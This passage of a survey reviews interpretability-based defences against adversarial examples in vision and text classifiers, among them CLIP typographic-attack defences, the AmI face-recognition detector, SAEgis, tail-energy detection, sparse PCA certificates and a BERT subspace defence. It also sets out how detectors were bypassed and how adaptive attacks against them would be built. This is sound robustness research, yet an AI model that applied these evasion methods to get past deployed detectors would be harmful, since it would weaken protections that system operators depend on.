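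They used only the last layer against typographic attacks, so their results do not show which layer is best for removing text. They compared layers on two other tasks, in which an irrelevant property misleads the classifier. In CelebA, hair colour interferes with recognising gender. Removing features worked best at layers 7 and 8, where it raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%. In Waterbirds, the background interferes with recognising the type of bird. Layer 2 worked best there, raising accuracy on the worst-affected group from 22.4% to 24.6%.

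When Joseph and colleagues accepted a loss of up to four percentage points in other groups, the best layers became 9 and 5, with worst-group accuracies of 86.7% and 36.6%. They suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features, and local ones such as hair in later layers. The best layer therefore depends on the feature and on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. Removing the model's own neurons instead of SAE features gave almost no benefit at any layer.

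### Removing whole attention heads

An attention head is coarser than an SAE feature because its output can point in many directions. But it is part of the original network, so a defender can switch it off without training an SAE. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) began by using linear probes to find where CLIP recognises written words. Accuracy at identifying the word rose sharply in the second half of the network, while accuracy at identifying the object rose gradually. Attention layers generally raised both, and MLP blocks tended to lower them.

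Hufe and colleagues then ranked the heads by the share of the class token's attention to image patches that went to patches containing text. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to text, 0.3 to other patches and 0.1 to the class token itself, its score for that image is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. A head with a high score does not necessarily cause the error, so they tested the heads one at a time in order of score. They added a head to the set to be removed if removing it improved accuracy on images with added words. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten consecutive heads brought no improvement.

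The final sets ranged from 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model to 29 of 480 in the second largest. Hufe and colleagues set these heads' contributions to the class token to zero and left the patches' vectors unchanged. They also tested keeping the heads but shifting their attention. Moving attention from the patches to the class token weakened the attacks, and moving it back strengthened them, which is good evidence that these heads carry the misleading text.

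On ImageNet-100 with added words, they also compared head removal with a simple alternative, in which a text detector finds the words and a filter blurs them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five sizes of model:

| Defence | B | L | H | G | bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 51.9 | 54.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Heads removed | 66.8 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Text blurred | 68.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
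| Both | 67.9 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 80.5 |

Blurring worked better than head removal for every model, and adding head removal to it brought no real improvement. Both defences kept accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images within a percentage point of the original. Hufe and colleagues point out that blurring requires running a text detector on every image, whereas removing heads requires no extra computation when the model runs. The comparison used printed text, which a detector should find easily, so the ranking might change for words on sticky notes.

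The main drawback of removing these heads is that CLIP reads text less well, which does not show up in its accuracy on ordinary objects. On a word-recognition test with a short list of candidate words, accuracy fell by 30.5 percentage points to 25.0% in the smallest model, and by 20.4 points to 54.5% in the largest. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the altered models only where resisting misleading text matters more than reading. Their example is a model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding words to the images reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it back to 81.4%.

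### Choosing the heads with sparse dictionaries

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They train a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each attention head, use its features to decide which heads process text, and suppress those heads.

Each feature gets two scores. The clarity score is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's output space, between the images that most activate the feature. It is high for a Siamese cat feature, because the images look alike, and low for a written word feature, because the words appear on unrelated objects. The text attribution score uses gradients to estimate how much of the feature's activation comes from patches with text. In heads whose features average unusually low clarity or unusually high text attribution for their layer, the method redirects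 all of the class token's attention to the token itself.

A gated version suppresses a head on a given image only if the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five models. ImageNet-100-Text-D is a set of photographs to which an image editor added words on things like neon signs and billboards:

| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
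|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution score, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

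The new methods lead on average, but their lead over Dyslexify on PAINT is negligible. Hufe and colleagues' own figures for PAINT average 72.2%, slightly higher than any in the table. On ViT-L/14, Dyslexify beat all four new versions on both RTA-100 and PAINT. The clarity score also lowered the largest model's accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points, though gating reduced this drop to 0.4 points.

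The methods do not seem to have been scored on the same Disentangling images, which may explain part of the large lead there. The individual accuracies for Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix correspond to whole numbers of images out of 180, and those for the new methods to whole numbers out of 160. If the 160 are a subset of the 180, the mismatch cannot explain the whole lead. Even if Dyslexify had failed on all 20 extra images, its average on the other 160 would be about 72%, well below the clarity score's 82.4%.

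Liu and colleagues also suppressed equally large random sets of heads, twenty times per model. The average change in accuracy on attacked images ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across models, and accuracy on clean images fell much more than it did with the selected heads. Suppressing the heads selected by clarity score did better than the best of the twenty random sets in every model, though only by 0.2 points in the largest.

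The sparse dictionary may not be essential. Liu and colleagues ranked the heads in two models by their gradients, without a dictionary. This ranking had correlations of 0.65 and 0.40 with the heads' measured effects, compared with 0.57 and 0.35 for the text attribution score and 0.71 and 0.40 for the clarity score. The clarity score requires a dictionary but no class labels or added text, so a defender can use it on ordinary images.

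Liu and colleagues leave the SAE defence by Joseph and colleagues out of their comparison, citing the availability of its code. Both papers include Defense-Prefix, so a rough comparison is still possible. On ViT-B-32, removing SAE features did 1 point worse than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100, 1 point better on PAINT and 4 points worse on Disentangling. Liu and colleagues tested Dyslexify, which removes heads, on ViT-B/16, a model of similar size with smaller patches. It did 2.3 points better than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100, 1.9 points better on PAINT and 0.5 points worse on Disentangling. Removing heads therefore looks slightly more effective, but the models and training data differ too much to be sure.

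Neither approach carries over easily to systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. Hufe and colleagues warn that many of these systems also use the patches' vectors, which still contain the text. Liu and colleagues switched off selected heads in the image encoders of three such systems. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on Gemma 3 and did not improve on InternVL3.5. On Gemma 3, switching off random heads worked about as well except on the hardest questions, where switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166.

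### Attackers who know the defence

The three groups tested their typographic defences on fixed sets of images, in which the text was not designed to defeat those defences. Hufe and colleagues argue that an adaptive evaluation is not feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable. This is a weak reason, because an attacker can try different words, fonts, sizes and positions and keep whichever image fools the defended model, much as Square Attack does with pixels. Pixel colours in and around the letters are also continuous, so an attacker could optimise them with PGD.

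Liu and colleagues list several adaptive attacks they did not test, including strongly warped text, handwriting, very low contrast, and text that acts through heads outside the selected set. Changing the wording alone would probably not help an attacker. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled symbols, the ranking of heads hardly changed in the smallest model, with a correlation of 0.98, so the heads appear to respond to how writing looks rather than what it means. The correlation was lower in a larger model, at 0.79.

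The gated version leaves a head on whenever its output stays below a threshold, so an attacker could search for text that changes the prediction while keeping every selected head just under its threshold. Permanent suppression prevents this but lowers accuracy on clean images more than gating does.

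## A detector built on interpretable neurons, and how it failed

The CLIP defences remove components to improve the model's answer, whereas a detector only checks whether the answer can be trusted. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) built AmI, a detector for face recognition. They reasoned that a network recognises an ordinary photograph from features a person could name, such as eye colour or nose shape, and that an attack barely alters these features, so the wrong answer must come from other neurons. Strengthening the neurons for nameable features and weakening the rest should therefore change the answer for an attacked photograph but not for an ordinary one.

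### Finding neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

Tao and colleagues worked with VGG-Face, a convolutional network that identifies people. Software outlined the parts of each face, and people labelled them as left eye, right eye, nose or mouth. Each neuron then had to pass two tests for an attribute, here the nose:

- Substitution: put other people's noses into a base photograph. The neuron passes if its activation changes by more than the median for its layer.
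- Preservation: put the nose from the base photograph into other people's faces. The neuron passes if its activation differs from the base photograph's by no more than the median.

Suppose the median change is 0.5 in both tests. A neuron that changes by 0.9 when the nose changes and by 0.2 when the rest of the face changes passes both. A neuron that changes by 0.9 and 1.4 in those two cases responds to the whole face and fails the preservation test.

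The substitution test checks that changing the attribute changes the neuron. Tao and colleagues also wanted to check the reverse, that a change in the neuron implies a change in the attribute, but working back from a hidden layer to a face is hard. They instead tested the logically equivalent statement that an unchanged attribute leaves the neuron unchanged. They ran the procedure on ten photographs, took a majority vote, and called the selected neurons attribute witnesses.

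The thresholds are relative, so roughly half the neurons in a layer pass each test on a given photograph, even if the layer does not represent noses. Combining the two tests and taking the vote narrowed the selection to fewer than 20 neurons per attribute in any layer. Some neurons were selected for more than one attribute. In the second pooling layer, which has 128 channels, the same three neurons were the witnesses for the left eye, the right eye and the nose.

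To check the selection, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses whether a face had a given attribute. It was right 93.5% to 99% of the time on one dataset, compared with 83% to 95.5% for a classifier that used a late layer of VGG-Face. But they had argued earlier that the presence of a nose does not identify a person. They also did not compare the witnesses with random neurons from the same layers.

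### Comparing the two networks

AmI runs each image through the original network and through an altered copy. In the copy, a witness with activation v becomes

v′ = εv + (1 − exp(−(v − min)/(βσ))) v

where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer, ε is 1.15 and β is 60. A witness two standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 18%. With β = 5 it would grow by about 48%, so a smaller β means more strengthening.

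If any other neuron's activation v is above the witnesses' mean μ, AmI multiplies it by exp(−(v − μ)/(100σ)), which reduces it by only 2% at two standard deviations (2σ) above the mean. In the pooling layers, AmI also crops the margins of these neurons' activation maps and stretches the remainder back to full size. If the two networks then predict different identities, AmI flags the image.

Tao and colleagues tested 100 attacked images for each attack and setting. In the table, paired numbers are for two choices of target, the first identity in the network's list and the one after the correct identity. Glasses are a printed pattern in the shape of spectacle frames. All figures are percentages:

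| Attack | AmI | Weakening only | Strengthening only | AmI without nose witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97 / 98 | 94 / 97 | 8 / 19 | 97 / 99 |
| Glasses | 85 / 85 | 71 / 76 | 16 / 19 | 78 / 84 |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels | 91 / 95 | 83 / 89 | 90 / 94 | 91 / 94 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 97 | 97 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 97 / 100 | 97 / 96 | 76 / 87 | 99 / 98 |
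| FGSM | 91 | 86 | 46 | 94 |
| BIM | 90 | 87 | 41 | 90 |
| Clean images flagged | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 27.4 |

AmI detected 94% of the attacks on average. Feature squeezing, an established detector that reduces an image's colour depth and smooths it, detected 55% and flagged 23.3% of clean images. On 1,000 photographs from another dataset, AmI flagged 9.0% of clean images.

### An attack that ignored the detector

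Tao and colleagues cited a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detectors, but they did not try to bypass their own. A few months later, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that their detector could be bypassed too.

His attack did not use the detector's gradients. He picked a wrong identity at random and altered the photograph until the original network was highly confident in that identity. He then checked whether the altered copy of the network gave the same wrong answer, and if it didn't, he tried another random identity. The median number of attempts was 25. For every photograph, he eventually found an image that both networks misclassified in the same way, so the detection rate was 0%, below AmI's false-positive rate.

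Each pixel could change by at most 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues had not stated a limit in their paper and supplied this one privately. Carlini notes that most earlier research allowed about three times as much, 8/255.

AmI's high detection rates are consistent with Carlini's 0%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would reject about 97% of individual images. An attacker with a copy of the detector can discard the rejected images and submit only the one that works. Carlini's result covers only untargeted attacks. Impersonating a particular person might take more effort, though he expected an attack designed against AmI to be much more efficient than random retries.

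### The dispute over the strengthening setting

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, defended AmI against part of this criticism but could not reproduce its published detection rates at the default β of 60. They detected only 19% and 40% of the patch attacks and 66% of the FGSM attacks. To match the published figures, they had to choose β separately for each attack, with values from 8 to 19, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

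They also reported that β = 5 detected all of Carlini's attacks. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, gave the full counts for images made with Carlini's code:

| Original network | Altered network | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Wrong | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Correct | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 3 | 0 |
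| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 6 | 1,320 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that the original network misclassified, but it also flagged 92% (4,948 of 5,385) of those the network classified correctly. The altered copy identified the right person in only 437 of 6,705 images. A detector that rejected everything would have caught the same attacks. The two networks also agree so rarely that a random search has few images to find, so the zero in the fourth row is weak evidence of how AmI would perform against a more deliberate attack.

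Ma and colleagues objected that Carlini had counted only the attacks AmI missed and not its false alarms. An attacker needs to get only one adversarial image past the detector, but Ma and colleagues are right that an evaluation needs both numbers, as their own result at β = 5 shows.

### The choice of neurons and the choice of test

AmI may have failed because its neurons were a poor choice or because Tao and colleagues never tested it against attacks designed to evade it. Direct evidence shows that the testing was inadequate, since even an attack that altered the image without taking the detector into account reduced detection to zero.

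The evidence about the neurons is weaker. Carlini did not examine which neurons mattered, and neither he nor Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen witnesses. The variations in the detection table are the closest thing to a control. Weakening alone, which applies to the non-witnesses, detected 89% of attacks on average. Non-witnesses make up about nine-tenths or more of every layer, so a detector that replaced the witnesses with an equally small random set would still weaken mostly the same neurons and might detect attacks about as well.

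Removing the nose witnesses barely affected detection, but the share of clean images wrongly flagged rose from 9.9% to 27.4%. Tao and colleagues took the stable detection rate as a sign that AmI is robust to the choice of witnesses. The false alarms suggest that the witnesses matter, though mainly for keeping the network's answers on clean images unchanged. Detection may come largely from disturbing the rest of the network.

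Some attacks are easy to disturb because they barely cross the boundary into the wrong class. Every version of AmI in the table detected at least 97% of the L2 Carlini–Wagner attacks, which keep the change as small as possible. Strengthening alone detected few of the patches, which make large changes. Carlini may have used high-confidence examples because they lie further inside the wrong class and are more likely to keep working when the network is altered.

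Better neurons might have reduced the false alarms or increased the number of attempts an attacker needed. But they would not have made AmI secure by themselves, because the altered copy has the same weights as the original and an attacker can look for an image that fools both.

### What an adaptive test of a detector requires

An adaptive attack on a detector has two goals, to cause an error and to get the image accepted. For AmI, one would look for a change d within the limit that minimises

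J_t(f(x + d)) + J_t(f′(x + d))

where f is the original network, f′ is the altered copy, and J_t is the loss measured against a wrong identity t. For a detector that flags any image whose score s exceeds a threshold τ, the attacker raises the classifier's loss while keeping s(x + d) below τ. The evaluation should count an attack as successful only if it achieves both goals, with the size limit and the threshold fixed in advance.

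A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if its gradients were uninformative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences and found that seven relied on uninformative gradients. Its new attacks bypassed six of the seven completely and one partially. Detectors that count active components are prone to the same problem, because most small changes leave the count constant, making its gradient zero. The attacker needs a smooth substitute, such as the total activation of the components being counted.

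A simple way to check the attack is to remove the limit on how much it can change the photograph. An attacker could then turn the photograph into an ordinary picture of someone else, which a usable detector has to accept. If the attack still fails, the attack is faulty.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors use components found by calculation, without people having to name them. The preprint *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, which inserts sparse autoencoders into a vision-language model with about three billion parameters. Each autoencoder has 32,768 components, of which 64 are active at a time. The researchers ran clean and attacked images through the model and scored each component by its highest activation multiplied by log(1 + n), where n is the number of image positions at which it was active.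 They kept the 256 components whose average score rose most under attack.

SAEgis counts how many of these components are active at each position, averages the counts, and flags an image if the average exceeds a threshold that 2% of held-out clean images would cross. Because it includes only selected components, this average should be more informative than Gorton and Lewis's count of all active components, which FGSM hardly changed in the last stage of ResNet18. The SAE's reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and attacked images, so it was not useful for detecting attacks.

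The best version of SAEgis combines three layers. When the researchers selected components and tested them on the same kind of images, it did about as well as a simpler baseline that compares activations with the average clean and attacked vectors. It did better than the baseline on unfamiliar images. In one test, the researchers selected components on medical images and tested on everyday photographs under one attack. The baseline caught all 100 attacked images but also flagged about 95 of 100 clean ones, while SAEgis caught 99 and flagged about 10. In another such test, SAEgis flagged about 22 clean images, eleven times its target. The baseline's main problem was false alarms, so setting a new threshold on clean images from the new source might remove much of the difference.

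When SAEgis used a single late layer, components selected with an older attack, SSA-CWA, detected only 30% to 58% of images from the newer M-Attack. Combining the layers raised this to between 90% and 99%, though the baseline improved about as much. The researchers did not test an adaptive attack. All three attacks they used came from earlier papers, and none was designed to keep the 256 components inactive.

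In his master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Rezaei (2026) projects a layer's activations onto the singular vectors of its weights. The detector's score, tail energy, is the sum of the squared coefficients for the 100 retained directions with the smallest singular values. Unlike Tao and colleagues, he included a control with random components. In several intermediate layers, the 100 directions used in the score separated clean images from those altered by two gradient-based attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-T, better than most random groups of 100 did.

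The signal did not extend to FAB-T, which looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, or to Square Attack. It also largely disappeared in an adversarially trained network. The table gives results for the larger of his two image classifiers, a WideResNet with 70 layers. The last row shows a system that sends suspicious images to the adversarially trained network instead of rejecting them:

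| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE success | APGD-T success | FAB-T success | Square success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Adversarial training | 75.2 | 51.9 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 51.1 |
| Tail energy, 2% of clean images flagged | 75.0 | 75.4 | 14.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Tail energy with rerouting | 75.2 | 35.7 | 15.2 | 86.1 | 88.4 |

An attacker can choose the attack, so the highest success rate in each row matters most. By that standard, adversarial training is the best defence, with a highest success rate of 57.3%, compared with 88.4% for rerouting and 97.8% for rejection. The rerouting figures are probably too favourable, because the attacked images seem to have been made against the standard network alone. The adversarially trained network misclassified 57.3% of the APGD-T images made to fool it, but APGD-T's success rate under rerouting levelled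 off at about 15%, even at thresholds where most images were rerouted to that network.

Rezaei left adaptive attacks to future work and noted that an attacker could try to reduce the tail energy while still causing an error. The gradient this requires is easy to compute because tail energy is a sum of squares. Square Attack succeeded almost 98% of the time against the rejecting detector, although nothing in the attack was aimed at evading it.

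## Defences that keep only selected components

A detector rejects an image whose components look suspicious. A defender could instead delete those components and classify what remains, which works if attacks rely on components the classifier can do without. There is some reason to expect this. Li and Li (2025) define robust features as strong and fragile ones as weaker but more numerous, and Elimadi built these definitions into his synthetic data. PCA ranks directions by variance, so keeping only the first few should preserve the strong features and drop many of the weak ones.

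### A certificate for a linear first stage

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, applied this idea directly to the pixels. Their network begins with a fixed linear stage, h = Wx plus a constant, and passes only h to a small classifier, called the head. The rows of W are components computed from the training images. The paper compares PCA, whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA also looks for high-variance rows of length 1, but it limits the sum of the absolute values of W's entries, which pushes most of them to zero.

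With a linear head and two classes, one can calculate exactly how much change the network tolerates. Let w be the head's weights. The sign of the score s decides the class, and

s = w · Wx + b = u · x + b, with u = Wᵀw

The vector u holds the effective weight of each pixel. An input change d moves the score by u · d, whose absolute value is at most ‖u‖₁‖d‖_∞ and also at most ‖u‖₂‖d‖₂. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

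‖d‖_∞ < |s| / ‖u‖₁  or  ‖d‖₂ < |s| / ‖u‖₂

This guarantee is called a certificate, and the two limits are certified radii. Take s = 0.2 and four pixels:

| Effective weights u | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity radius | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the dense weights, lowering every pixel by 0.1 brings the score to zero. With the sparse weights, the attacker has only one useful pixel and must lower it by 0.2. Sparsity helps here only against L-infinity changes, because changing one pixel by 0.2 has the same L2 size as changing four pixels by 0.1 each.

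With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each rival class k, using u = Wᵀ(w_c − w_k), where c is the predicted class. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack on their linear bottleneck from this vector with its sign reversed.

The certificate is possible because the map from input to components is linear. A change d to the input shifts the coefficients by Wd whatever the starting input, so one inequality covers every allowed change. The Jacobian of a ReLU network cannot provide this, because units can switch on or off as the input changes.

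### How much sparsity can help

Making a single component sparse can greatly reduce how far an attacker can move its coefficient. A component that weights all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit equally has an L1 norm of 28. One that weights 5% of them equally, the share Steunou and colleagues kept, has an L1 norm of about 6.3. If every pixel can change by 0.01, an attacker can move the dense component's coefficient by up to 0.28 and the sparse component's by up to 0.063.

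However, a head's combination of many sparse components can itself be dense. If four components each consist of a single pixel and the head gives each a weight of 0.5, u is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) again and the L-infinity radius falls back to 0.1. A hundred components that each use 5% of the pixels have enough nonzero pixel weights to cover the image five times.

Steunou and colleagues also argue that sparsity reduces the L2 norm of u, but their definitions do not support this. Every row of W has length 1 under both methods, so the squared entries of W add up to the number of components either way. PCA's rows are at right angles, so u has the same length as w. Sparse components need not be at right angles, so u may be longer than w. For example, with components (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and head weights of 1 and 1, u is (1.8, 0.6), which has length 1.90, while w has length 1.41.

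For a non-linear head, the argument relies on a Lipschitz constant L, the most by which the head can magnify a change in h. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the vector of class scores moves by at most

L · ‖W‖_(∞→2) · ε

where ‖W‖_(∞→2) is the (∞,2)-singular value of W. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the same quantity for universal perturbations, but here it holds for every input and every budget. For a projection from n dimensions onto r, it lies between √r and √n. With 100 components of a 784-pixel image that means between 10 and 28, so choosing better directions can improve the bound by a factor of 2.8 at most. With 200 components the limit is a factor of 2. The head's own L matters as much, and a sparse first stage does not guarantee a small one.

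The range comes from *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which had already used sparse PCA to certify the robustness of deep image classifiers. Steunou and colleagues' claim to be the first to evaluate sparse PCA as a defence is therefore too strong. Awasthi and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The more the copies agree, the larger the L2 radius it can certify. Dividing that radius by the ∞→2 norm of the projection gives an L-infinity radius.

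On CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 components in each colour channel and certified a norm of at most 30.22, compared with 55.42 without a projection. An L2 radius of 1 then becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.033 instead of 0.018. These limits apply to an image's frequency coefficients (from the discrete cosine transform), not its pixel values. Calculating the norm exactly is NP-hard, so they developed a fast algorithm that gives a reliable upper bound. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) also had to work around this difficulty.

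### PCA and sparse PCA under attack

Steunou and colleagues tested a non-linear head with two hidden layers, to which the exact certificate does not apply. They used MNIST handwritten digits and a two-class task of distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They kept between 100 and 200 components and ran FGSM, 40-step PGD, a 20-step attack with momentum, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for both methods.

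On MNIST, when FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, accuracy fell below 80% with PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, it was near chance with PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. The gap was even wider under the iterative attacks. Sparse PCA also did better on the aeroplanes and frogs, though accuracy was lower overall and its lead under Square Attack was slight. Keeping more components improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness.

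The gradient-based attacks differentiate through the linear stage, so they already target the directions that the retained components preserve. The comparison between PCA and sparse PCA is therefore fairly convincing for L-infinity attacks. The L2 results are less informative because the budget never exceeded 0.2. A change of 0.2 to each of 784 pixels has an L2 length of 5.6, so the L2 attacks were much weaker than the L-infinity attacks. Sparse PCA still had some advantage under L2 attacks, which the certificate does not predict. Perhaps the heads trained on sparse components had larger margins or smaller weights. Steunou and colleagues did not compare either method with an ordinary network that takes the whole image as input.

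### A clean-signal subspace in a text classifier

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subspace Defense*, moved the projection to a hidden layer. They used BERT, a language model that converts a text into a single vector, which is then passed to a linear classifier. They collected these vectors for clean film-review sentences and attacked versions of them, and calculated the singular values of three matrices: the clean vectors, the attacked vectors and the differences between them.

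The singular values fell off quickly for the clean vectors and for the differences, but more slowly for the attacked vectors. Zheng and colleagues conclude that clean signals and perturbations each occupy a low-dimensional subspace and that the two hardly overlap. (In ResNet18, by contrast, Mikriukov and colleagues needed hundreds of directions to describe 90% of a perturbation's variance.)

The singular values only partly support the conclusion. If the perturbations lay entirely within the clean subspace, the attacked vectors would too, so the slower decline suggests that some of each perturbation lies outside it. But the decline does not show how much. For example, if clean vectors vary along (1, 0) and perturbations along (1, 1), the attacked vectors fill two dimensions, yet half of every perturbation's squared length lies in the clean direction. Measuring the angles between the clean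 and perturbation subspaces would show how much they overlap.

Zheng and colleagues found more direct evidence by projecting the attacked vectors onto the first p principal components of the clean ones. Task accuracy remained high even for small p, and robustness improved. Projecting onto the main components of the attacked vectors instead did not help. With p = 2, the projection onto the clean components also removed most of the unusually large activations that the attacks caused.

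Their full defence learns the subspace during training. One linear layer compresses the vector h to a few dimensions, another expands it back to ĥ, and the classifier receives only ĥ. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the classification loss on attacked examples, which PGD produces by changing the word vectors
- the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖²
- a constant times the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between ĥ and the discarded part h − ĥ

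HSIC is zero only when two quantities are statistically independent, which is stricter than being uncorrelated. For example, if a retained coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the discarded one is its square, the two are uncorrelated, but the first determines the second. PCA guarantees only that the retained and discarded parts are uncorrelated, although Zheng and colleagues describe them as independent. They added HSIC to reduce the traces of the perturbation left in the retained part.

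They tested BERT on six tasks with attacks that query the model and edit the text until the answer changes. TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms, and TextBugger also introduces misspellings. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, with the strongest of four other defences for comparison:

| Task | TextFooler: no defence | TextFooler: best other | TextFooler: subspace | TextBugger: no defence | TextBugger: best other | TextBugger: subspace |
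|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 5.3 | 71.0 | 78.6 | 15.0 | 71.9 | 83.5 |
| AG News (topics) | 14.7 | 36.0 | 49.3 | 40.0 | 56.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 6.1 | 29.4 | 46.3 | 28.7 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 4.7 | 17.0 | 33.5 | 10.5 | 25.9 | 43.1 |
| MNLI (inference) | 7.7 | 18.4 | 21.6 | 4.3 | 22.6 | 33.5 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 24.8 | 47.2 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 46.0 | 35.3 |

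The subspace defence does best on five tasks, and its clean accuracy stays within a percentage point of the undefended model's. On QQP it does much worse than RobustT, which searches for a robust subnetwork inside BERT. The defence worked best with a subspace of 5 to 10 dimensions, compared with BERT's 768. Putting a ReLU between the two linear layers reduced robustness by about 3 points with five dimensions and 10 points with ten.

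Ablations by Zheng and colleagues suggest that the improvement depends on the independence term (HSIC), although they attribute most of it to the projection. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler was 34.7% without the projection, 41.3% with the projection but no HSIC, and 78.6% with both. On SST-2, the projection without HSIC did slightly worse than no projection at all. It is unclear why the independence term helps so much. TextFooler chooses words by how much they affect the model's output, so a term that made the model extremely confident would hinder the search without necessarily making the model more robust. Testing attacks that don't depend on the model's confidence would help rule this out.

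### Attacks that stay inside the retained components

A defence that keeps only selected components must keep the ones that distinguish the classes. Suppose clean positive reviews have the hidden vector (1, 0), negative ones have (−1, 0), and an undefended classifier computes h_1 + 2h_2. An attack that moves a positive review to (0.8, −0.5) changes its score to −0.2, so the classifier labels it negative. Keeping only the first coordinate restores a positive score of 0.8. An attacker who knows this will look for edits that push h_1 below zero, and no projection can block those edits without removing the difference between positive and negative reviews.

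Zheng and colleagues ran their text attacks against the defended model, whose classifier receives only the retained components, so every successful attack must have changed those components. On SST-2, TextFooler reversed about half of the defended model's correct answers. It had no information about the subspace and found its edits by trial and error. An attack that used the model's weights to choose edits for their effect inside the subspace would probably succeed more often, but Zheng and colleagues did not report one. The defence also has no certificate that limits the damage, because the mapping from text to h is non-linear.

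For images, Arjun Bhagoji and co-workers proposed keeping only the first K principal components and classifying those with a fully connected network. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this defence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They trained 26 such networks on MNIST, with K from 9 to 784, and attacked each one through its retained components. The network that was hardest to attack kept 25 components. Fooling it required changes nearly three times as large, on average, as fooling the network that kept all 784.

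An ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate than the defended network, at 99.5%, and attacks on it required even larger changes. To test the projection without changing the architecture, Carlini and Wagner projected each image onto K components, converted the result back into an image and passed it to a convolutional network. The projection gave no additional robustness. Sparse PCA might do better than ordinary PCA in this test, but Steunou and colleagues used only fully connected heads.

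Carlini and Wagner also explained why attacks on MNIST seem to disproportionately affect the last principal components, a pattern Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had used to detect attacks. Pixels near the border are almost always zero in MNIST, so the last components consist mainly of border pixels, and the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Attacks usually change these pixels slightly, but an attacker can avoid doing so. On CIFAR-10, clean and adversarial images did not differ in this way. PCA on hidden layers was no more reliable. A detector by Xin Li and Fuxin Li caught 62% of attacks on MNIST at its first layer while flagging 37% of clean images.

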